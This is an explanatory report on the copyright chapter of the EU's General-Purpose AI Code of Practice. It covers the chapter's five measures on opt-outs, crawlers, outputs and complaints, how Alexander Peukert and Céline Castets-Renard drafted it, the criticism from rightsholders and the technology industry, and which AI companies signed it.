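# Reception and criticism of the copyright chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted under Alexander Peukert

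## What the copyright chapter requires and how it was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary text that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help AI companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, drafted the copyright chapter. Organisations of authors, publishers and other rightsholders called it too weak, while industry groups called it too burdensome. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as Corinne Khayat of the law firm UGGC Avocats reported. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

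### The duty, the exception and the opt-out

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The AI Act puts duties on the model's provider, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Two of these duties, both in Article 53, concern copyright.

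The copyright chapter deals with the copyright policy duty in Article 53(1)(c). A provider must have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights" (related rights belong to performers, record producers, press publishers and the like). The policy must in particular cover opt-outs, which rightsholders use to keep their works out of automated analysis. Article 53(1)(d) sets a second duty, the training summary, which is a public summary of the content used to train the model. Providers write it on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The AI Office drew up the template separately from the Code, and every provider must fill it in, whether or not it has signed the Code.

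The policy duty also covers providers of open-source models, who are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules. It applies wherever the training took place. The legislators explained in *Recital 106* that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. Supervision is fairly light. Under *Recital 108*, the AI Office checks whether a provider has met the duty but does not go through the training data work by work.

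Anyone who copies a protected work needs the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies, and collecting training data usually means making a very large number of copies. The most relevant exception is Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which permits copying for text and data mining. The directive defines this broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The exception applies only if the miner has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online works.

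Take a newspaper whose articles anyone can read on its website. A company may copy them for text and data mining without asking, until the newspaper reserves its rights. After that, as the legislators spelled out in *Recital 105*, a model provider that wants to mine the articles needs the newspaper's authorisation. (Scientific research has a separate exception, and rightsholders cannot opt out of that one.)

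The courts must also decide whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. In the slides of a Tokyo lecture, *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union*, Peukert (2026) cites a 2025 ruling in which the Hamburg Higher Regional Court treated the making of the LAION dataset, a collection of links to 5.85 billion images, as text and data mining. On the training of generative models, he refers to a question that a national court had put to the Court of Justice of the European Union in the *Like Company* case. He thinks such training can qualify.

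### The five measures

The copyright chapter contains one commitment, to draw up, keep up to date and implement a copyright policy, and five measures that specify what this involves. In the final text, Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories (the providers that sign) "commit" to some things or "will" do them, but are only "encouraged" to do others. Peukert's Tokyo slides list three encouragements in the whole chapter, one in Measure 1.1 and two in Measure 1.3. Several later criticisms concern these encouragements.

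Under Measure 1.1, signatories commit to have a copyright policy for all the general-purpose AI models they place on the EU market, and to assign responsibility for it within the company. They also commit to describe the policy in one document that incorporates the other measures. The drafters encourage signatories to publish a summary of the policy and keep it current. Because this is only encouraged, a signatory can leave both the policy and any summary unpublished without breaking a commitment, although Measure 1.3 requires some disclosure about crawlers.

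Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy what they find. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply when a signatory runs crawlers, or has someone else run them on its behalf, to collect data for mining and model training. Under Measure 1.2, which covers lawful access, signatories commit not to circumvent technical barriers that protect works, and in particular to respect paywalls and subscription models. They also commit to keep their crawlers off websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright and related rights on a commercial scale". An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

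This second commitment, the blacklist, applies only to sites that a European court or authority has found to be infringing. Without such a finding, a signatory could crawl a site it knows trades in pirated books and not break the commitment. The crawling might still be illegal, since the text and data mining exception covers only works to which the miner has lawful access.

Measure 1.3, on opt-outs, is the longest of the five. It first commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, a file that sets out which pages of a website crawlers may visit. Peukert and Castets-Renard specified the version published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, and any later version that the IETF shows to be feasible for both AI providers and rightsholders. The chapter names no other opt-out protocol.

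Signatories also commit to identify and comply with other machine-readable protocols, for instance metadata attached to a file or to its location on the web. A protocol qualifies if an international or European standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, rightsholders have widely adopted it, and the interested parties have generally agreed on it in discussions that the EU facilitates. Under the second route, wide use by publishers is not enough without that agreement. In his slides of April 2026, Peukert still described this as a commitment to comply with "future opt-out standards" and noted that the EU process had started with a consultation in 2025. So for at least the Code's first months, robots.txt was the only opt-out signal that every signatory had clearly promised to obey.

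Signatories also commit to publishing information about their crawlers, the robots.txt features the crawlers follow, and their other measures for honouring opt-outs. They must give rightsholders a way to be notified automatically when this information changes, such as a web feed.

The drafters also encourage signatories to support the work on opt-out standards and to join good-faith discussions with rightsholders about them. Finally, they encourage signatories that run a search engine, or control a company that does, to take "appropriate measures" so that respecting an opt-out does not directly harm the indexing of the content in that search engine, but signatories do not commit to this. Publishers may hesitate to opt out of AI training if they fear that their pages will then drop out of search results.

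Measure 1.3 also has limits. Rightsholders may opt out in any appropriate manner, including ways that no signatory has promised to detect. The crawling commitments also do not cover a signatory's training on datasets that a third party scraped independently. The drafters added only that copyright law continues to apply to such material.

Measure 1.4 covers model outputs. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, such as a song lyric, closely enough to infringe copyright. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against such outputs, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions. For open-source models, where a prohibition could conflict with the licence, they need only alert users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. The measure applies whether the signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies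 it to another company. It contains only commitments, not encouragements, but it leaves signatories considerable discretion because the drafters prescribed no particular safeguard and set no threshold for how often a model may produce infringing outputs. A recital also makes the provider's size relevant wherever a commitment calls for proportionate measures.

Under Measure 1.5, signatories commit to name a point of contact for rightsholders and set up an electronic mechanism for complaints about breaches of the chapter's commitments. Rightsholders' representatives can also use the mechanism, including collective management organisations, which administer rights for many authors. Signatories commit to act on complaints diligently, without arbitrariness and "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one from the same rightsholder that they have already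 answered. Each signatory handles the complaints it receives, with no fixed deadline and no outside body to decide them. A rightsholder who wants a ruling on infringement still has to go to court.

### What following the chapter proves

Under Article 53, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with their duties until a harmonised standard (a technical standard from the European standards bodies) exists. Compliance with such a standard would create a legal presumption in the provider's favour. The Code gives providers less protection, since adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, according to the Code's statement of objectives.

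The effect is even weaker for copyright law. Peukert and Castets-Renard wrote in the first recital that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights", and in the second that interpreting this law is a matter for the courts. Signatories remain responsible for checking, before they copy anything in a member state, that their measures comply with that state's version of the rules.

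Peukert has described this as a three-layer structure. Copyright law forbids unauthorised use unless an exception applies, the AI Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law, and the Code offers a way to comply with the AI Act. For example, a photographer might reserve her rights in an appropriate form other than robots.txt. A signatory whose crawler obeys robots.txt and copies her pictures may have kept its commitments under the Code, and the AI Office may count that in the signatory's favour. The photographer can still sue for infringement, and having signed the Code is not a defence.

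Signing the Code makes supervision easier for providers. In its questions and answers on the final text, the European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith during the year from 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which Peukert suggested they could do by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission also maintained that the Code "does not impose obligations" and adds nothing to the Act, but industry critics disagree.

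### Who wrote it, and when

Independent experts, rather than the Commission or the companies, wrote the Code. The AI Office appointed them to chair working groups, and by the end thirteen of them had developed the text, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Peukert, professor of civil, commercial and information law at Goethe University Frankfurt, became co-chair for copyright. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described him as a copyright specialist with more than 25 years' experience and a founding member of the European Copyright Society, which he chaired in 2023/24. Castets-Renard, the vice-chair for copyright, is a law professor at the University of Ottawa who works on the regulation of AI, digital copyright and online platforms.

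Their task was to draw on submissions from all sides and work out what internal compliance rules a provider needs for its models to align with EU copyright law, according to Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*. The process began with a public consultation in July 2024, which received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting that September. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December.

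The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. In an introductory note to the copyright section of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Peukert and Castets-Renard wrote that they had kept the core of the earlier drafts but made it simpler and clearer. For example, five measures in the second draft had become two.

Between drafts, Peukert met separately with many of the interested parties and kept a public record of the meetings. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and on the rightsholders' side Getty Images, the German press agency dpa and the International Confederation of Music Publishers. (Rightsholders later disputed whether the process as a whole had been fair to them.) In the last week of June 2025, he discussed the final version with the governments of Germany,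 Italy and Finland.

By then the text was late. Article 56 of the AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, and the final version appeared more than two months after that. In *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, blamed pushback from several stakeholders. Goethe University attributed the delay mainly to the intensive coordination between the drafters and the Commission, including its copyright department. The two explanations are compatible, since outside pressure may well have made that coordination harder, but the university's account is closer to the drafting. The university also says the Commission's influence on the Code is hard to overstate, because no draft went out before the Commission's hierarchy had seen it, and the finished text needed approval from the Commission and the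 member states to have any legal effect.

That approval was an adequacy assessment, in which the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found that the Code adequately covers the duties in the AI Act. Lawyers have argued over whether this was the right procedure. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before those duties began to apply. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission noted that the Code has no formal performance indicators but accepted its reporting commitments as adequate for now, and repeated that taking part does not replace a provider's obligations under copyright law.

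## The rightsholders' case that the chapter is too weak

On 30 July 2025, two days before the Commission published its adequacy assessment, 40 organisations from the cultural and creative sectors formally stated that they were dissatisfied with the Code in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). IFPI represents the recording industry worldwide. The other signatories included unions and associations of journalists, composers, actors, translators and illustrators, as well as the companies that publish or produce their work, such as newspaper publishers and film producers. Creators and these companies often bargain against each other over pay and rights, so their agreement carries some weight.

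The coalition called the outcome "a missed opportunity". It wrote that legislators designed Article 53 to help rightsholders enforce their rights, but that rightsholders' feedback "has been largely ignored", to the sole benefit of AI companies that continuously infringe copyright. It asked the Commission to revisit its measures and enforce Article 53 "in a meaningful way". It also asked the European Parliament and the member states to challenge the process.

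The coalition attacked three texts together: the code of practice, which contains Peukert's chapter; the Commission's guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover; and the AI Office's template for the training summary. The complaint that the public will learn too little about the works used in training concerns the template, not the copyright chapter. Peukert has noted that the AI Act lists the training summary among the subjects for a code of practice, yet the AI Office kept the template in-house and presented its preliminary ideas to the participants only once.

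The coalition makes three complaints that apply to the chapter: that the Code does not meaningfully implement the copyright policy duty, that it does not strike a fair balance, and that it came out of a process that disregarded rightsholders. The coalition did not name any specific measure, however, so its statement gives little help in judging the text.

### From the third draft to the final text

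Rightsholders had been much more specific in March. Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* that a coalition including IFPI and the international federations of journalists and film producers rejected the third draft on 28 March 2025. The Commission answered that the Code was a compromise and that it would look at the final draft before deciding whether to approve it.

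STM, the trade association of academic and professional publishers, published the full text of the rightsholder coalition's *Joint statement on the third draft*. The coalition objected that providers had to make only "reasonable efforts" on several points, that robots.txt was the only opt-out method they had to obey, and that the complaints mechanism did not oblige them to resolve anything. It wanted the Code to persuade providers to seek permission before using protected works. It concluded that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". This was a real alternative, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if there were no code. In July the coalition no longer said it would prefer no code.

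Peukert and Castets-Renard changed the text on all the points in the following table between March and July.

| Subject of the complaint | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers off officially recognised sites | Commitment to keep crawlers off them |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to comply with qualifying protocols | Commitment to comply with qualifying protocols |
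| Information about opt-out compliance | "Reasonable measures" to inform rightsholders, for example by publication | Commitment to publish the information |
| Complaints | Mechanism for submitting them | Commitment to act on them within a reasonable time |
| Third-party datasets | "Reasonable efforts" to find out how the data was crawled | No commitment |

Four of the five changes favour rightsholders. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* likewise found that many of the changes went their way, "but not entirely so". Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations that had taken part in the copyright working group, welcomed "notable gains for rightsholders" in *Final AI Code of Practice Published*. It said almost all the relevant measures had been upgraded from efforts to commitments, except those on publishing the copyright policy and on keeping opted-out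 content visible in search engines.

The measure on model outputs also became stricter. The third draft, which the European Commission published in March, required signatories to make reasonable efforts against memorisation only where it led a model to produce infringing outputs "repeatedly". The final measure has no such threshold. According to Communia, Peukert explained the change at the last plenary meeting by saying that "memorisation" is a technical term without a legal definition.

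Communia opposed some of the rightsholders' demands, such as output filters, which it considered a risk to fundamental rights, but it agreed with them on opt-outs. According to Communia, Peukert insisted throughout the drafting that the Code could require full compliance only with robots.txt, because no other international standard existed. Communia and the rightsholders replied that the commitment should extend to any standard that emerged later, and Communia said that the drafters "finally answered our calls" in the final version.

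In the last round of drafting, the drafters turned several commitments to make an effort into firm promises, and three of the changes in the table correspond directly to the coalition's criticisms from March. The claim that the drafters largely ignored rightsholders therefore fits this round poorly. But they hardly widened the range of cases that the promises cover, and most of the remaining complaints are about this.

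### What the commitments leave out

Signatories still do not have to publish their copyright policy or a summary of it. According to Communia, the second draft required providers to be publicly transparent about their policy, while the third only encouraged them to be. Rightsholders may therefore find no published information on how a company selects its training data or who in the company is responsible for copyright. They have to rely on the AI Office, which can request the policy.

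Communia overstated the change when it wrote that the final version had dropped "all public disclosure commitments". The third draft gave publication only as an example of how a signatory might inform rightsholders about its crawlers and its handling of opt-outs. The final text requires publication. Rightsholders can therefore learn which signals a company says its crawlers obey, but not what the rest of its policy contains.

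The one clear step backwards was the removal of checks on third-party datasets. Many developers train on collections that others have scraped from the web. The third draft required signatories who used such a collection without the rightsholders' permission to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers had followed robots.txt, for instance by reading the collector's website or asking the collector. They did not have to check individual works. The coalition complained in March that the measure watered down the provider's responsibility. The drafters then deleted it. According to Communia, Peukert explained that all categories of stakeholders had criticised it.

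The deletion hurt rightsholders less than it may seem, because the measure obliged a signatory only to seek information, not to act on it. A company could have learned that a dataset's collector had ignored every robots.txt file and still have trained on the data without breaking this commitment. Even so, the inquiry would have left a record that the company knew, which could have mattered in a later lawsuit, and a signatory can now avoid creating that record by not asking.

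Culture Action Europe objected that signatories promise to avoid only sites that infringe "on a commercial scale", which seemed to imply that non-commercial piracy is acceptable. Since the commitment relies on official lists, the organisation also asked whether only listed sites would count as piracy. That is largely the case under this commitment, which covers a site only once a court or authority has recognised it as infringing. In March, the coalition had already called the group of excluded sites "narrow and incomplete" and said it did not reflect how people distribute pirated works online.

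Goethe University was more favourable, stating that the rules "certainly preclude a Wild West approach" in which companies at times deliberately trained on content from well-known piracy sites. Meyer, for example, reported evidence from an American lawsuit that Meta had knowingly trained its models on LibGen, a library of pirated books. The university is right about signatories that send their crawlers to recognised pirate sites. But the commitment covers only crawling, and the Code no longer includes checks on data from other sources. A signatory that obtained a ready-made collection of pirated books from a third party would probably not breach the Code. The rightsholder would have to prove any infringement in court without being able to rely on the Code.

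The last gap concerns opt-outs made through protocols other than robots.txt. The chapter covers these protocols only if they are either formally standardised or widely used and generally agreed at EU level, a condition Culture Action Europe singled out as a remaining weakness. The drafters made the duty firmer but tightened the standardisation requirement. The March draft accepted protocols from a "cross-industry standard-setting process", whereas the final text requires adoption by a standardisation organisation. AI providers take part in the EU talks on agreeing protocols, so they can delay an unstandardised one by withholding agreement.

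### A musician's opt-out

Communia called robots.txt unsuitable for music and audiovisual works that reach the public through third-party platforms. For example, a singer may not want AI companies to train on her recordings, which anyone can watch on a video platform without logging in. Only the platform can edit its robots.txt file, and if it lets AI crawlers in, a signatory's crawler may collect her songs without breaking the robots.txt commitment. She can ask the platform to block the pages with her music, but the Code doesn't require the platform to agree.

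She might instead try to attach her reservation to the recording as metadata, but she would depend on whoever produced and uploaded the file. AEPO-ARTIS, a federation of performers' collective management organisations and one of the July signatories, said that performers lose control of the metadata once their performance is part of a recording, even when they entrust the choice to a collective management organisation. Even if the producer adds her reservation, the code's signatories have promised to look for it only when the metadata protocol meets the conditions above.

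A musician whose songs are on another company's platform can still state her objection on her own website. Copyright law determines whether that counts as an opt-out, but no signatory has promised to find the statement and match it to her recordings on the platform. The complaints mechanism will not help her much either, because it covers breaches of the chapter, and a crawler that followed the platform's robots.txt file may not have committed one. The commitment on technical barriers would protect her songs if they were behind a paywall, but the platform decides whether to put them there. A newspaper that runs its own site doesn't have these problems, because it controls both the file and the paywall.

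### The search for agreed protocols

The Commission began to look for further opt-out protocols five months after the Code appeared. Its consultation ran from 1 December 2025 to an extended deadline of 23 January 2026, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. In the questionnaire, which Open Future (2026) reproduced with its answers, the Commission said it would compile "a first list of the machine-readable opt-out protocols". It started from seven technical solutions that the EU Intellectual Property Office had identified in a 2025 study.

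CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary by the association of picture agencies, records strong disagreement between rightsholders in the replies. After a workshop on 2 June 2026, CEPIC urged the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, which has carried rights information inside photographs for more than 20 years. Metadata suits agencies that control their image files, but not performers who lack that control. AEPO-ARTIS wanted a central registry where performers could record an opt-out without access to the file or the website.

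Technology companies objected too. *Copyright & AI* (De Champris, 2026), an article for a blog of the technology industry association CCIA, argued that none of the seven solutions was fit for purpose. Metadata, for example, is routinely stripped from files and cannot reliably show who owns a work. The article also reported that participants on all sides had disagreed at the June workshop, that the Commission had postponed the second one, and that it had excluded technology trade associations from both. Individual AI companies could still take part, since the Commission planned to invite signatories by default, as SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* noted.

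No agreed list appears to have come out of this by the autumn of 2026. Creative Commons, which is known for its open licences, still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs in *Key Issues* (2026), its notes of 19 October for a new Commission consultation. It also complained that tools such as robots.txt are not respected. The consultation, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), opened on 29 September and covered the use of protected content in AI among other subjects.

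The most promising idea for the singer is an opt-out registry. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission wrote that it was still finalising a study of whether one was feasible. The registry would use digital fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from its content, so an opt-out could apply wherever the song appeared, with or without the platform's cooperation.

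At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, all signatories of the Code, announced that they would voluntarily support a new opt-out from AI training by 2027. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explained that a website could use it to refuse AI training by all crawlers with a few lines in robots.txt, instead of blocking a growing list of crawlers one by one. The proposal had no official status at the IETF, although an IETF working group on AI preferences had been developing related standards for nearly two years. Cooper traced that group's origin partly to the drafting of the Code.

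This could help publishers with their own websites more in practice than anything the EU talks have produced so far. It would not help the singer, because the platform would still write the file. Unless the IETF adopts the proposal or the EU talks endorse it, the companies' promise to support it rests mainly on their own announcements, not on the commitment to honour other protocols.

### Access to the drafters

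The coalition's complaint about process is harder to test than its complaints about the text. In March it wrote that the drafters had "largely ignored or dismissed" its comments even though it had taken part constructively. Peukert has acknowledged that the chairs had no duty to reach consensus. They could adopt rules that most stakeholders rejected, and he says they did. The rejection of a comment is therefore weak evidence that the drafters failed to consider it.

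The AI Office invited AI providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Other participants could submit written comments, but their organised live contact with the chairs was limited to four plenary meetings, where only a few could speak. Peukert describes the providers' position as privileged and notes that it raised concerns. He defends it in an account of the whole drafting process, which he does not present as a reply to the coalition.

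His first argument is a legal one, that Article 56 of the AI Act refers to providers "participating" in drawing up a code, while civil society and other stakeholders may "support" the process. He adds that only providers can sign the Code and have to fulfil the duties, and that they best understand the technology and its limits. Finally, the chairs could meet separately with anyone who asked.

This is a good reason to consult providers closely on what a crawler or an output safeguard can do. It is a weaker reason to consult them closely on how much protection rightsholders should get, because providers have no special expertise on that question and have an interest in a low standard. The separate meetings could correct the imbalance only if rightsholders used them as much as companies did.

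Peukert published a diary of his meetings. Goethe University explained that the AI Office had encouraged such meetings and that he published the diary because of the risk of undue influence and damage to his reputation. The university's list has 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025.

| Type of entry | Number | Organisations or places |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 9 | OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney |
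| Technology associations | 2 | AI Chamber, Bitkom |
| Rightsholders | 5 | German press agency dpa (twice), Getty Images, International Confederation of Music Publishers, STM |
| Researchers | 4 | European Copyright Society members (twice), individual researchers (twice) |
| Governments | 4 | Germany (twice), Italy, Finland |
| Think tanks and foundations | 2 | Lisbon Council, Open Future |
| Conferences and lectures | 6 | Munich, Berlin, Athens, Paris, Hamburg, Glasgow |
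| No name given | 2 | Online meetings on 16 January and 16 April 2025 |

Technology companies and their associations account for 11 entries in the diary, against five for rightsholders. Even if both unnamed meetings were with rightsholders, the technology side would still have had more. The diary doesn't list refused requests, so the difference may simply reflect who asked for meetings. It also leaves out Castets-Renard's meetings and covers only Peukert's. Two of the July signatories, the music publishers' confederation and STM, discussed the third draft with Peukert separately. He also presented the first draft at a Berlin conference of Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' organisations.

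Meetings were only one source of influence. The AI Office chose the chairs, who worked unpaid, and framed the questions in the opening consultation. It then worked with them constantly and gave them legal advice, sometimes with the Commission's copyright unit. Peukert says the chairs did the drafting, and not always in a way the Commission embraced. But the Code also needed the Commission's approval and companies willing to sign it. He concludes that the published text already reflected the "positions and red lines of all key actors", because otherwise it could not have been signed and approved within three weeks.

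Peukert singles out the chairs, the AI providers and the Commission with its AI Office, but not rightsholders. Rightsholders could comment on the text, but the drafters never needed their consent, whereas the Code would have had little practical effect if the main providers had refused it. This supports the coalition's suspicion that its views counted for less, though it does not show that any particular provider dictated a measure. He also concedes that accountability for the result is unclear, since there was no formal vote and no single actor controlled the drafting, the signing and the approval.

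Outsiders cannot yet trace individual changes to their origin. All the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids them from disclosing drafting details until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Until then, Communia's report from the last plenary is the main public explanation of why the drafters removed the dataset checks, and it does not identify which objections persuaded them.

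## The industry's case that the chapter demands too much, and who signed

The technology industry objected to the chapter on 10 July 2025, the day the Code appeared, and earlier than the rightsholders' coalition. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote in the association's press statement *AI Act* (2025) that the Code as a whole "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", and that the copyright section "has worsened, with new disproportionate measures outside the Act's remit". The statement's examples were complaint handling, "specific requirements for search engines" and "vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms".

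CCIA's members include Google, Meta and Amazon, according to Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*. Google and Amazon later signed the Code, but Meta refused.

Lawyers disagree about whether the measures have a basis in the AI Act. But CCIA also presented them as new and mandatory, and the drafts show how far both descriptions are accurate.

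### Complaints, search engines and new opt-outs

The draft that the European Commission published in March already included the contact point and the mechanism for filing complaints. The final text added only the commitment to act on complaints, so CCIA was right that the drafters had added complaint handling.

The burden depends mostly on the number of complaints, which could be large for a company that crawls much of the web. The drafters limited it by requiring complaints to be precise and substantiated. Small providers may find it harder to invoke their size here than under the measure on outputs, because the recital about size depends on the word "proportionate", which Measure 1.5 lacks. They would have to rely on the flexibility in the phrase "reasonable time".

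CCIA's point about search engines is mostly wrong. The provision is only an encouragement, though CCIA called it a requirement. It doesn't seem to have been new either, since Culture Action Europe listed it among the few provisions that the drafters had not strengthened. CCIA could have argued instead that companies find it hard to ignore a regulator's encouragement.

The objection about opt-outs is much better. Signatories committed in July 2025 to comply with protocols that nobody had yet identified. The text sets no timetable for the EU talks on unstandardised protocols and doesn't say who decides when a protocol is "generally agreed". The talks since then have been inconclusive, which supports CCIA's criticism.

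By September 2026, De Champris worried instead that the Commission would settle the matter by itself. De Champris argued that the Commission may only facilitate discussions and should not impose technical standards. One protocol under discussion, TDMRep, came from French publishers in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, but the consortium has not adopted it as a standard. De Champris warned that mandating such protocols would fragment the web and raise compliance costs.

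The chapter gives signatories some protection against this, because a list that the Commission drew up alone would not meet the condition of general agreement. But "generally agreed" need not mean unanimous, and the text leaves open whether the Commission could find general agreement despite objections from several large companies.

The section had "worsened" for AI companies in that most of the changes since March made it stricter. Lawyers cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* pointed to the firmer rule on piracy sites and saw the section as evidence that the Code had become a quasi-regulatory framework. CCIA's statement did not mention the main concession to companies, the removal of the checks on third-party datasets.

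### What Meta, xAI and Google said

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code on 18 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the decision in a LinkedIn post. Kaplan wrote that the Code brought "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reported that he also shared European companies' concern that this "over-reach" would hold back the most advanced AI models in Europe.

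None of these reasons mentions copyright. Kaplan's complaint about scope resembles CCIA's and may well have covered the copyright chapter, but CCIA made the same complaint about the safety and security measures too. Meta has since signed neither of the other chapters, though it could have signed one or both, so copyright was probably not its only objection.

xAI did name copyright. On 31 July 2025 the company wrote on X that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on safety and security, as Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported for Reuters. It described requirements in the other parts as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as "clearly (an) over-reach". The post covered the AI Act and the Code together and did not say which provision went too far. If xAI's real objection is to the Act's copyright policy duty, refusing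 the chapter does not help it, because the duty applies anyway.

Google signed with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it warned that "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could "chill European model development and deployment". It did not say what the departures were. Kroet, in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*, attributed the statement to Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

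Google, one of CCIA's largest members, judged the Code less harshly overall than CCIA did. It wrote that the final Code "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the version the drafters had started from, and thought the text good enough to sign, hoping that the Code "as applied" would work well. This doesn't directly contradict CCIA, since Google was discussing all three chapters and CCIA singled out one.

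### The list of signatories

By Peukert's count, 26 companies accepted the first invitation to sign. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026, but only 21 in September:

- from the larger technology companies and AI laboratories, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow;
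- from the other developers, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

Eight small firms, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had disappeared from the list since April, and AI Studio Delta had joined it. The Commission's page gave no reason for the departures, which matter little for rightsholders because all the large developers on the list stayed. Meta was still absent in September, and the Commission still listed xAI only for the safety and security chapter.

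Of the eight technology companies in Peukert's meeting diary, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the September list of signatories, while Adobe, Alibaba, Hugging Face, Meta and Midjourney are not. The chapter's commitments therefore don't bind Midjourney, one of the best-known makers of image generators, but it must still comply with copyright law and, to the extent that it is a provider, the AI Act.

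### One code or three

xAI's partial signature raised a legal question that the AI Act does not answer. Article 56(7) lets providers of ordinary models limit themselves to the parts of a code on Article 53, which here means the transparency and copyright chapters. This makes sense because the safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". xAI did the reverse: it accepted the duties for the most advanced models and left out those that apply to everyone.

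The Commission's documents were inconsistent on whether a provider could sign only some chapters. The Commission had spoken of a single code throughout the drafting, and its signature form commits a company to the Code as a whole. But it published the final text as three "separately authored" chapters. In its guidelines of July 2025, it wrote that a provider opting out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code "in that respect", which implies that the provider keeps the rest. It then applied this to xAI, which must show compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

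Peukert concludes that there are in practice three codes. He argues that if the Commission accepts xAI's choice, which the Act doesn't mention, it should also accept a company that signs only the copyright chapter or only the transparency chapter. He doubts that the Court of Justice will ever rule on the practice, because it benefits providers and no dispute will arise as long as the Commission accepts it.

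Letting companies sign chapters separately weakened the copyright chapter's position. If companies had to sign the whole code or none of it, one that disliked the copyright rules would also have to give up the benefits of signing on safety. Instead, it can refuse the copyright chapter and lose only the benefits for copyright. The effect has been small so far, since only xAI has done this, according to the Commission's list.

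### Is it cheaper to refuse?

CCIA claimed that "signatories remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", but the European Commission promises that signing will reduce a provider's administrative burden and give it more legal certainty.

A provider that refuses to sign the chapter has to show that its own copyright policy is adequate. It may also receive more requests for information, according to Peukert's summary of the Commission's announcements. The Commission may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

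These differences have had financial consequences since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explained that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures. The Commission can also fine any provider, signatory or not, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

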